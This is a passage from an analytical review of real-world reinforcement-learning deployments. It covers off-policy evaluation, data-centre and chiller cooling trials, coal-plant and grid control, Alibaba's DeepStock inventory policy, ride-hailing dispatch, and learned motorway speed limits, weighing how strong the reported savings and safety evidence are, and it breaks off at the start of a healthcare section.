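The doubly robust estimator scored low, although *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that people often assume such methods outperform the alternatives. According to Rawat, later benchmarks have found that no estimator is best in every setting and have linked reliability to coverage.

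Choosing the estimator's own settings is also difficult. Comparing Q(s, a) with its target on records kept out of training can favour the wrong settings, because the squared difference includes random variation in the next state as well as errors in Q. Suppose a state worth 5 leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or one worth 10, which then yields a reward equal to its value. The correct values give squared differences of 25 at the first step and 0 at the second. Wrong values of 2.5 and 7.5 for the later states give 6.25 at each step, so they appear better because their average is lower.

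van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid squaring this difference. They multiply it by the gap between two candidate value functions and average the result over the records, so that the random variation tends to cancel out. Each candidate is compared with all the others, and the one with the smallest worst-case score wins, after an adjustment for imperfect candidates. The method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament on a simulated hopping robot and about as accurate on another benchmark.

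Estimates from past records can also help teams plan live tests. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses doubly robust estimates to screen candidate policies before an experiment. Some error is acceptable in screening if the team keeps several candidates, including any that the logs cover too poorly to judge.

Even with randomised records, an estimate may be too imprecise to show which policy is better. Rawat describes how Liao and colleagues analysed data from an app that randomly sent activity suggestions to 37 people over 42 days. The team estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps in the following half hour, compared with sending none, but the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

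Most improvements over an established controller are also too small to confirm from past records. Rawat finds that gains measured in live use are typically one or two per cent, whereas in the pricing simulation fitted Q-evaluation undervalued the best policy by about 6 per cent on the random log. A team would need a live experiment to confirm a gain that small and to find out whether the plant or the patients have changed since the records were made.

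## What have energy deployments shown?

Cooling is one of the easier parts of the energy sector for live experiments, because temperatures change slowly and the old controller can resume control within minutes. Power plants and grids tolerate less error, and the evidence for learned control there is weaker.

### The chiller trial

Luo and colleagues ran their switchback test on two chiller plants. They alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based program for about three months at each plant. One plant cools several university buildings, and the other cools a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller tried a promising action whose effect was still uncertain in 5 per cent of its decisions.

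The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based program at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial building. These figures cover the chiller plants, not the fans that blow cooled air into the rooms. Engineers had tuned the rule-based program while preparing the buildings for the trial, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger gain over an average plant. But an owner could get part of that larger gain by tuning the existing rules, without a learned controller.

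Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high demand, the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves the controller fewer options, so a plant in a hot climate might save less. At one site, the cumulative saving grew during the test, which ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021. Luo and colleagues suggest that it may have grown because the models had more data, the team fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for savings. The trial cannot separate these effects, so the growth is not proof that the controller was still learning.

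Part of the saving came from dividing the work differently between the cooling towers and the chillers. Towers that run harder return colder water to the chillers, which then need less power. The rule-based program kept a fixed temperature target for this water. The learned controller varied the target and usually set it lower, and the plant used less power overall at those settings.

The controller also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. The supply water had to stay at or below 7.2°C, but the thermometer inside a chiller read 1.1°C higher than the one used to check the limit. A chiller set to 7.2°C therefore produced water at 6.1°C, colder than necessary, so the controller set it to 8.3°C. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would produce water 1.1°C above the limit until new data corrected the model.

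The team inferred comfort from the 24 limits on sensor readings, which do not measure how the occupants felt. The learned controller met these limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based program did, and some limits were too tight for either controller. The plants evidently delivered much the same cooling as before.

The old program took over when no action was permissible or when the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either Trane or the research team could switch off the learned controller at any time.

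Luo and colleagues list six obstacles. Four are among the nine challenges described earlier, and the other two are separate operating modes and the mixture of fast and slow effects. The records also needed a lot of work, because the team found missing values, sensors stuck on one reading, physically impossible readings, and limits written in different units from the sensors they applied to. A checklist from the first site made the second site much quicker to prepare.

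The trial was too short to test the team's modifications one by one, so it is unclear which ones the savings depend on. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, and that large-scale use will require much less engineering per building.

### Google's data centres

The chiller controller built on an earlier system for Google's own data centres. In 2016 Google introduced software that recommended cooling settings, but operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a successor that applies the settings itself. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of settings would produce. The software discards actions with uncertain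 predictions and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that stays within the safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checks that action against its own limits. Operators can return to the rule-based program at any time.

Gamble and Gao report an efficiency improvement of 12 per cent at launch and around 30 per cent nine months later. They measured power per unit of cooling and compared it with the data centres' past performance. This measure allows for changes in the amount of cooling, but weather and equipment changes could still account for part of the improvement. Daily alternation, as in the chiller trial, would have removed much of their effect.

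It is also unclear whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* called it that, but Gamble and Gao never use the term. Their description would also fit a program that learns to predict energy use and then searches for good settings. Rawat does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it is.

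Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, provide the best public evidence for calling the data-centre system reinforcement learning. They say its core algorithm is similar to their own, which they describe as a form of policy iteration, a method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. But "similar" does not specify which details the two share, and their controller predicted energy use only 15 minutes, or three steps, ahead. Both systems are close to the boundary between reinforcement learning and predictive control. So even if the 30 per cent saving was real, it is weak evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

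### A policy trained only on records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used no live exploration. They worked in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. Room A had 11 air-cooling units and Room B had 10. Each unit blows air past pipes of chilled water, and the learned policy set each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes.

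Each unit's existing controller was a PID controller, a standard feedback controller that responds to the gap between a measurement and its target. The training data came from these controllers, with about 180,000 samples over 20 months in Room A and 140,000 over 15 months in Room B. The data covered only a narrow range of actions, so the team needed a method that could generalise slightly beyond that range.

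They first trained a model of the room's thermal behaviour. It is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked points. The points here are sensors and cooling units, and the links join neighbouring sensors and connect each sensor to the units that affect it. The network compresses the state and action into short lists of numbers, z_s and z_a. One function, f, predicts how z_s will change in the next step. Another, g, starts from the later state and predicts the change back. Training penalises any disagreement between them:

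‖f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a), z_a)‖²

If f predicts a change of +0.3 and g predicts −0.3, the penalty is zero. If g instead predicts −0.1, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. Zhan and colleagues call this property time-reversal symmetry and describe the method as physics-informed, though it includes little physics beyond the room's layout and this consistency check. The two predictions could be consistent and still be wrong about how much a fan cools a particular rack.

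The policy π then maximises

λQ − (π(s) − a)² − (disagreement penalty)

where Q is the estimated value of the policy's action, a is the logged action and λ is a scaling factor. The second term keeps the policy near the records, as in other offline methods. The third discourages actions for which the forward and reverse predictions conflict, which is meant to make small departures from the records safer.

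The reward includes the temperature limit as a penalty. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, the reward loses an amount proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − 25)), where 25°C is the limit. The expression equals 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C, so the penalty begins before the limit and grows steadily beyond it. The reward also falls with the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power rises with the cube of speed. Slowing a fan by 10 per cent cuts its power by about 27 per cent.

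A reward penalty does not guarantee that a policy will respect safety constraints, so the team added other precautions. Before connecting a policy, they evaluated candidates on past records and inspected their outputs. Once a policy was running, they averaged each command with the previous four to prevent abrupt changes. The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four units per room, then six, then all of them.

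| Units under learned control | Test periods in 2024 | Saving in Room A | Saving in Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Parts of 7, 8 and 9 May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 16% | 16% |
| All | 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 21% | 20% |

The baseline for the whole table is PID control for 6.5 hours on 5 May and 7.5 hours on 6 May. Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads, but the highest savings still come from comparing one or two days in autumn, including nights, with a few daytime hours in spring. A separate check makes a purely seasonal explanation less likely, because when the policy took over all the units in autumn, their energy use fell clearly while server load and incoming water temperature stayed stable.

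The team also ran the policy on four units in Room B from 17 June to 1 July, and then the PID controllers from 2 to 16 July. The policy used less cooling energy per unit of server energy at every load level, and its advantage grew with the load. This comparison is fairer because both runs lasted two weeks in the same season, although the weather may have differed between them.

The savings apply only to the air-cooling units, which used 4 to 6 per cent as much energy as the servers. The best result in Room A lowered that ratio from 4.32 to 3.40 per cent, a saving of about 5 kilowatts for servers drawing 550 kilowatts. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which might have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, which is reassuring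 but does not show how much electricity the chillers used.

### How much safety evidence is 2,000 hours?

The policy ran for a total of more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without a recorded violation. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, n hours without one give a 95 per cent upper bound on that rate of about 3/n per hour. For 2,000 hours, the bound is 0.0015 per hour, or one violation every 28 days. The trial is therefore strong evidence against weekly violations, but it does not rule out one every month or two. It would take about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation to show with the same confidence that they happen less than once a year.

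Even this calculation is generous, because it treats all hours as equally informative, when during many of them the PID controllers still ran most of the units in the room and could compensate for the policy's mistakes. The PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25°C throughout their own two weeks, so the limit may not have been hard to meet. Zhan and colleagues do not report how the policy handled rare emergencies such as a chiller failure, which matter most for safety.

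However, exceeding the 25°C limit used here would not necessarily have caused damage. According to Wang and colleagues, a common class of server tolerates up to 32°C.

The team ran harder tests on a small rig with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a limit of 22°C. Each method controlled the rig for six hours at each of three load levels. Conservative Q-learning and an earlier learned controller saved energy but exceeded the limit, whereas the new method stayed within it throughout. Multiplying the new method's temperature penalty by 5 or 10 made little difference to energy use, so the result did not depend on one carefully chosen weight. These runs are good evidence that the method keeps temperatures within the limit in ordinary conditions, but they are too short to show much about how it performs in rare ones.

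### Meta's airflow control

In 2024 Meta described a learned policy that controls only the amount of air supplied to the servers. Most of Meta's data centres use outside air for cooling and mist it with water when it is too warm or dry. Moving less air saves fan energy, and on hot or dry days it also saves water.

Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator of the building. Each simulation starts from conditions in the historical records and predicts the results of different airflows. The policy then learns from the choices that earned the highest rewards. The simulator can also simulate weather and server loads that are missing from the records, which should help in unusual conditions and in new buildings that have no records.

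Meta's policy has controlled airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. It reduced fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and temperatures stayed within the permitted range. Several years of operation cover far more kinds of weather than a three-month trial. However, Meta published few details of how it calculated the savings. It compared the policy's airflow with the old program's setting and noted that the difference converts easily into fan energy. If fan power follows the cube of airflow, a 20 per cent energy saving requires only about 7 per cent less airflow. Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres when it published these results.

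The four cooling projects measured their savings in different ways.

| Project | Comparison | What the saving refers to | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Rule-based program on alternate days | Chiller-plant energy | 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues | PID control in selected periods | Energy of the air-cooling units | 14–21% |
| Meta | The old program's airflow setting | Supply-fan energy | 20% |
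| Gamble and Gao | Past performance | Power per unit of cooling | About 30% |

The project with the strictest comparison reported the smallest savings. Four projects are too few to establish a pattern, but the table does not show that Google's controller is three times as good as the one in the chiller trial. Simulated results are even harder to compare. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reported a 22 per cent improvement over a model-based controller, but both controllers ran only in the EnergyPlus building simulator.

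### Coal-fired power stations

A power station's boiler has many more settings than a cooling plant, and a bad combination can disrupt the supply of electricity. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system installed at four coal-fired stations in China. The system recommends settings for the coal feed, air valves and other equipment, and human operators decide whether to apply them. The screen marks a setting in yellow if it differs moderately from the recommendation and in red if it differs greatly.

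For each station, the team used one to two years of records from more than 700 sensors, which it reduced to between 100 and 170 state values and 30 to 50 actions. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 80 per cent and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 20 per cent. Training penalises breaches of limits on pressure, temperature and power output, and uses a Lagrangian method to set the weight of these penalties.

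The team built a simulator from the same records. It follows the order of the physical process, with separate parts for grinding the coal, burning it and producing steam. Since a simulator learned from logs can be badly wrong about unfamiliar actions, they screened its output in two ways. They added small random changes to the inputs and discarded predictions that varied too much as a result. For the remaining ones, they estimated how common the state and action were in the records, and reduced the reward r of uncommon ones to

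r / (1 + κ(l − p))

where p is the estimated density, l is the threshold below which the reduction applies, and κ sets its strength. With κ = 5 and a density 0.2 below the threshold, the policy receives half the reward.

The simulator predicted the records more accurately than four standard alternatives. But the chiller team found that a model can score well on this test without capturing the effect of actions, so live tests were still necessary.

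In six tests at two of the stations, each lasting one to about two hours, the maximum gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. Modern units already reach 90 to 94 per cent, so small gains are valuable. The team estimates that a 0.5 per cent improvement in a 600-megawatt unit would save over 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

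But these tests compared each unit only with its own condition at the start. The highest of many fluctuating readings will usually exceed the first one, even if nothing has improved on average. Operators might also have achieved some of the gain themselves by concentrating on efficiency for an hour. Other measurements do suggest a real effect. In the best test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping. A test that alternated between periods with and without the system over several weeks would show whether the improvement lasts, which the annual coal saving depends on.

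### Power grids

Grid control has to keep voltage, frequency and the flow on every line within limits at the same time. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a voltage controller called Grid Mind and tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard model grid with only 14 connection points.

Later studies used data from real networks. In *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used planning cases from the grid company in Zhejiang province, China. Their first controller adjusts power stations across a wide area to relieve overloaded lines. If that is not enough, other controllers move demand between lines at local substations.

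*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid, one of the world's most heavily loaded regional grids. Two of its five trained controllers corrected the frequency and left no lines overloaded in all 20,000 cases. The other three also corrected the frequency every time, but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

*Reinforcement Learning for Battery Energy Storage Dispatch augmented with Model-based Optimizer* (2021) describes a controller trained to schedule batteries on a local network while limiting the number of voltage violations. To speed up learning, the controller learns from demonstrations by a conventional optimiser that has a model of the grid. It receives a reward of 1 when it matches the optimiser's action and 0 otherwise.

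Real operating data make simulated tests more relevant, but a model still calculates what each action does to the grid. Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE, also uses simulation. Entrants write programs to keep a simulated network running through changes in demand and line failures. A blackout ends the run, and the next run starts with the network intact. The competitions are useful for comparing algorithms, but a good score is not evidence that a program would operate a live grid safely.

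### Why a grid needs stronger evidence

An overheated server room mostly affects the equipment inside it, and there is usually time to turn up the cooling. But a grid fault can spread, because electricity immediately takes other routes when a line fails. Suppose three parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each and are each carrying 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each. Unless someone quickly reduces the flow, protective equipment disconnects one of them, and the last line has to carry all 240 megawatts and fails too.

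Grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line. If three lines each carry 60 megawatts and one fails, the other two would carry 90 each and stay within their limits. A policy trained to cut costs might learn to use up that spare capacity, and its results would look good until a line failed. The safety constraint therefore has to cover both the grid's present state and what would happen after each possible failure.

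The need for speed also rules out some safeguards that work elsewhere. An operator at a coal-fired station has minutes to consider a recommendation, but the East China controllers calculated a response in under 20 milliseconds. Having a person check each response would lose most of that advantage in an emergency. Automatic checks would have to replace human review, using a grid model that stays accurate during the fault.

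Live testing alone cannot provide enough evidence either. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a controller causes less than one major failure per decade would take about 30 years of operation without a major failure, by the same calculation as for the server rooms.

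## What have logistics and transport deployments shown?

Logistics and transport companies get results much sooner than power grid operators, who may wait years for a serious fault to test a controller. An online retailer orders stock for thousands of products every week, and a ride-hailing company matches drivers with passengers every few seconds. Most mistakes waste only money or time, so these companies can test policies in live use.

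### How DeepStock decides what to order

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that restocks the warehouses of Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping platform. The policy decides how many units of a product to order for a warehouse, typically every four or seven days. The goods usually arrive five or seven days later.

The state has two parts. The first lists the number of units in the warehouse now and the number due to arrive on each of the coming days. The second is a set of 190 values describing the product and its market, such as its supplier, profit margin, delivery time and upcoming promotions.

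A neural network could output the order directly. In DeepStock, it produces a target for total stock, which inventory planners call a base stock, and the software calculates the order from that:

order = max(target − stock held − stock on the way, 0)

Suppose a product sells 10 units a day, the policy orders every 7 days, and deliveries take 5 days. After today's order, the units in the warehouse and on the way have to last until the next order arrives in 12 days, so the target might be 150 units, made up of 120 for expected sales and 30 in reserve. With 40 units in the warehouse and 70 on the way, the policy orders 40 more.

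Having the network set a stock target instead of an order quantity prevents obvious mistakes even when it has learned very little. If it always ordered 110 units a week while customers bought only 70, stock would grow without limit. With a fixed target of 150, it would replace what customers had bought since the last order, and order nothing if the warehouse already had enough.

The team also made the target scale with demand. The network outputs five coefficients, which the software multiplies by four measures of past and forecast demand and a constant. If the coefficients add up to 15 days of sales, the target is 150 units for a product that sells 10 a day and 15,000 for one that sells 1,000 a day. This helps one network learn from very different products. Neither change rules out any order, because the network could in principle learn to cancel their effect.

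Alibaba trains the policy in a simulation that replays real demand. The simulation assumes that customers would have wanted the same goods whatever the policy had ordered, so it can calculate the result of a different order. When a product sells out, nobody records the customers who would have bought it later that day, so Alibaba estimates this missing demand from the time the stock ran out.

Training penalises a high stockout rate (the share of days that end with no stock left) and a long turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales). Each extra percentage point of stockout rate adds about the same penalty as two extra days of turnover time.

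In an offline test on 5,000 products, removing the two changes from the learning algorithm raised the stockout rate by 10.1 percentage points and lengthened turnover time by 6.1 days. Each version had only ten training runs, of about a day each, to find good settings, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

### How much stock did DeepStock save?

Alibaba has published three sets of results from live use.

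| Period | Products | Comparison | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products, chosen because they had stock problems | Change in the other 90% | −9.53 days | −0.83 points |
| April 2025 | All imported products | Simulation of the old policies | −1 day | No clear change |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old policies | −2 days | No clear change |
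| July–August 2025 | Imported products | Same months in 2024 | −20% | No noticeable increase |

The July 2024 pilot probably overstates the new policy's benefit. Products with unusually bad stock levels tend to improve anyway, for example when an oversized delivery sells. The other 90 per cent had less room to improve, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened to the problem products under the old policy. Alibaba could have avoided this bias by applying the new policy to a random half of the problem products and comparing them with the other half.

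The April 2025 rollout covered ordinary products as well, and the gains were much smaller. No imported products were left under the old policies, so Alibaba simulated what those policies would have done, using the actual order dates and delivery times from that month. It then compared the simulated results with the new policy's real ones. If the simulation left out a common cause of excess stock, it would make the old policies look better than they were, while an error in the estimated demand could bias the comparison in either direction. Simulating the new policy the same way and comparing the output with its real results would have shown how large such errors were.

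Some of the old policies already used reinforcement learning, and the rest forecast demand and then calculated the best order, so the gains do not measure the benefit of reinforcement learning over conventional planning. Domestic products improved more partly because they previously had a cruder version of the order calculation.

The 20 per cent fall in summer 2025 suggests that the system stayed stable when Alibaba retrained the policy during that period, but many other things may have changed since the previous summer.

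Assuming average stock worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that the April improvement cuts this by 350 million yuan and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. The costs of developing and running the policy would have to come out of that saving. By October 2025, the policy was ordering all the stock that Alibaba itself manages on Tmall, which covers over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse pairs.

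### One policy for bestsellers and slow sellers

Alibaba had used reinforcement learning for some of its products since 2020, but the earlier version needed a separate model for each group of similar products. Bestsellers had to stay in stock, while avoiding a surplus mattered more for slow sellers. Xie and colleagues say it was difficult to apply what a model had learned from bestsellers to slow sellers because slow sellers provide little data, but they report no test of this.

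Each group needed its own data preparation, networks and tuning, and a dedicated team of algorithm scientists to maintain them. The forecasting method needed a team of engineers but only one or two scientists, so Alibaba kept using it for much of its range.

DeepStock replaced the separate models with one, but its benefit still varies with sales volume. In April 2025, it cut turnover time by 4.04 days for the fastest-selling domestic products and by 0.64 days for the slowest-selling ones.

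Alibaba aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which cannot cover all of a year's seasons and sales events. The summer 2025 comparison does not test how well the policy performs across those seasons and events, because Alibaba chose July and August for their lack of major promotions.

### Amazon's training method

According to Xie and colleagues, Amazon trains its inventory policy by simulating orders and sales over a whole period, then calculating how a small change to each weight in the policy's neural network would alter the total cost. It adjusts the weights to reduce that cost, without using a value function. The method is much less sensitive to training settings than the algorithms Alibaba tried.

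When Xie and colleagues applied this method to Alibaba's data, its best version had a turnover time 2.8 days shorter than DeepStock's but a stockout rate 2.2 points higher, which is slightly worse overall by Alibaba's weighting. In their tests on synthetic data, the method tended to overfit when there were few training examples and did at least as well as the alternatives when there were enough. These tests compare ways of training a policy, so they don't measure how well Amazon's own warehouses perform.

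Citing Amazon's work, Rawat writes that a good prediction followed by a fixed rule can match or beat a more elaborate learned system, with much less engineering, if a company's decisions do not affect the conditions it will face later. Ride-hailing does not meet this condition, because every trip changes where a driver will be for the next one.

### Location values in DiDi's dispatch

Sending the nearest free driver to each rider can leave the city centre short of drivers if too many trips end in quiet suburbs. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the ride-hailing company DiDi uses reinforcement learning to take this into account.

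Every two seconds, DiDi's software gathers the waiting passengers and available drivers and scores each possible pair. A standard optimiser then finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. The learned part is V(s), the future income that a driver at location s can expect. For a driver at s and a passenger going to s′, the score is

p × [w₁ × fare + w₂ × (γV(s′) − V(s)) − w₃ × pickup distance]

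where p is the probability that the trip goes ahead, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights. The software first converts the three terms to a common scale.

For example, suppose a driver's present location is worth 50 in future income. A trip with a fare of 20 to a place worth 30 has a net value of 20 + 30 − 50 = 0. A trip with a fare of 15 to a place worth 55 has a net value of 15 + 55 − 50 = 20. If the other terms are equal, the optimiser ranks the second trip higher despite its lower fare.

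The software updates the location values every ten seconds from the latest matches. Early in the day, these values are based on few trips, so the software gives more weight to the fare. It shifts weight towards the location values as the day goes on.

DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, alternating every three hours with a conventional matcher that ignored future trips. The table shows the changes relative to that matcher. The completion rate is the share of requests that end in a completed trip, and the answer rate is the share that a driver accepts.

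| City | Requests | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 6.08 million | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% |
| I | 4.46 million | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% |
| IV | 1.04 million | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% |
| V | 0.47 million | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% |
| VI | 0.19 million | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% |

Driver income rose by an average of 1.34 per cent when cities are weighted by their number of requests, but by only 0.58 per cent when each city counts equally. Income fell in City V, the second smallest market. In City VI, the smallest, income rose slightly but the completion rate fell more than in any other city.

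Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that a conventional matcher already works well in small cities because drivers and passengers are sparse. Chance could also explain the difference, because the results have no confidence intervals and City VI had about a thirtieth as many requests as City II.

DiDi's simulator predicted an income gain of 4.28 per cent in City I, more than twice the live result, and 1.36 per cent in City II, close to the live result. The live system lacked some features of the simulated one, so simulator errors may not be the only reason for the gap in City I.

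In late December 2021, DiDi switched a whole city to the new system. Comparing that city with 36 others, the team estimated an improvement of about 5.3 per cent in an undisclosed combination of performance measures. The two-week test is better evidence, because this rollout covered only one city over a short period that included the New Year.

### Lyft and Uber

Lyft's matcher also adds the change in a driver's expected earnings to the fare. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first documented ride-hailing matcher to learn in real time, although DiDi introduced a similar system at about the same time. Earlier systems learned their values from past records and left them unchanged for perhaps a week.

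Real-time learning helps when demand departs from its usual pattern. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, Lyft's driver values rose above those of the previous week, then came back down several days later. Lyft calculates each value as a weighted sum of factors such as area, time and vehicle type. It decided against a neural network, which it considered too opaque for such a critical system.

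In 2021 Lyft ran switchback tests in all its regions. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, because the matcher can move drivers only by giving them passengers going the right way. Lyft therefore needed test periods longer than four hours. DiDi's three-hour periods may have been too short to show the full effect.

With the new matcher, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 5 to 4.35 per cent of requests. Rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and the share of rides rated five stars rose by 1 per cent.

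Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. That figure comes from the company's own models and has no published margin of error, so it is less certain than the fall in unmatched requests. The tests also took place during the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic, when drivers were often in short supply. Better positioning may be worth less when there are plenty of drivers.

An early version of Lyft's matcher did not account for some complications of the service and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. One complication is that Lyft often assigns drivers their next passenger before they have dropped off the current one. Another is that the same car may qualify for several types of ride.

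Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a matcher that the company uses in over 400 cities. Uber learns driver values offline and retrains the model every week. Idle periods in the records count as zero reward, so places where drivers often wait a long time get lower values. If the model's predictions become less accurate, the matcher automatically gives them less influence. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52 per cent and rider cancellations fell by 2.2 per cent.

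Live tests at all three companies found a small average benefit from accounting for the value of a driver's next location, though each company assessed its own system. Some drivers may still lose out, such as those who now get fewer long trips because the destinations have low values.

### Learned speed limits on a motorway

Variable speed limits warn drivers to slow down before they reach a queue. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller on the I-24 motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. On 8 March 2024, the controller took over the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of road, and it was still operating a year later.

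Every 30 seconds, the controller picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour for each gantry. All the gantries use the same policy. Its inputs are the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit just chosen for the next gantry down the road. The controller starts with the gantry furthest ahead and works backwards, so it can lower the limits in steps towards a queue. The reward favours low limits in congestion, a smooth reduction before it, and high limits where traffic flows freely.

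The team trained the policy entirely in a simulation of eight gantries on a seven-mile stretch, assuming that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs. They then ran it on live traffic data without letting it control the signs, and refined the rules around it.

An action mask stops the speed limit from dropping by more than 10 miles per hour between gantries. Other rules keep the limits close to the actual traffic speed and below the legal maximum. Another rule removes isolated high limits, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

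The team's main measure of the policy's reliability is the share of its choices that needed no correction by these other rules, which was up to 98 per cent. That figure is for westbound traffic and excludes gantries with a legal maximum below 70. With those gantries included, the share was 81 per cent westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. The 98 per cent figure also averages over day and night, so it includes times when the road is empty and choosing 70 is easy. In peak hours, even without the lower-limit gantries, the shares were 93 and 86.5 per cent.

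The team compared the learned controller with the rule-based program it had replaced by running the old program on the same traffic without showing its limits to drivers. They used roadside cameras to measure traffic speeds along four miles on 15 weekday mornings. When vehicles were about to slow below 30 miles per hour, the learned controller had posted the 30 mph limit in 88.6 per cent of cases, while the old program would have done so in 74.4 per cent. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent respectively.

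The learned controller's measured success rate depended heavily on the source of the measurements. It appeared to be 98 per cent when the team used the radar sensors that also supply the controller's inputs. Radar data average out brief slowdowns, so the controller and the test missed many of the same brief slowdowns.

The controller also responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old program. Reports at the traffic centre took more than nine minutes, and some staff began to treat unusual speed limits as a sign that something had happened.

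The effect on crashes is much less certain. Variable speed limits began on this road in June 2023 under the rule-based program, and the team compared crashes in the year before that with crashes in the year after. The learned controller ran for only about the last three and a half months of the second year.

Crashes at times and places where the system lowered the speed limit, or would have done so, fell by 14 per cent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Other crashes rose by 12 per cent, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The 26 per cent reduction that Zhang and colleagues report is the sum of these two percentages. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

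Any reduction in crashes under the new limits may be due mostly to variable speed limits in general, rather than to reinforcement learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study that found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes after the introduction of a variable limit system that did not use reinforcement learning.

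### What a mistake costs

A bad stock order leads to lost sales or ties up money in unsold goods, and the policy can partly correct it a few days later. A bad match between driver and passenger makes the passenger wait or cancel, and wastes the driver's time and fuel. On the motorway, a misleading speed limit could contribute to an injury, but drivers can still see the traffic ahead, and fixed rules keep the posted limits close to the actual speed of traffic.

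A wrong dose can do permanent harm, and hospitals also have fewer ways than transport and logistics companies to find out which policy is better. DiDi's two-week test covered about 12 million requests and produced results within minutes or hours. A hospital cannot switch a patient between two policies every few hours if the first treatment is still acting. Nobody can replay an illness with a different drug the way Alibaba can replay last quarter's demand with different orders.

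Ride-hailing companies could also introduce learning gradually, because a conventional optimiser still makes the matches and the companies can reduce the weight of the learned values at any time. But Azagirre and colleagues wrote in 2023 that policies that keep learning during use were still mostly limited to games, simulations and relatively low-risk tasks.

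## What has been shown in healthcare?

Researchers have trained many treatment policies with reinforcement learning, but few have been used to treat patients. In most studies, researchers train a policy on hospital records and also use records to estimate how well it would perform. Most systems used with people decide when to send a health prompt to a phone, where a poor decision causes little more than annoyance.

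### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each a patient needs.

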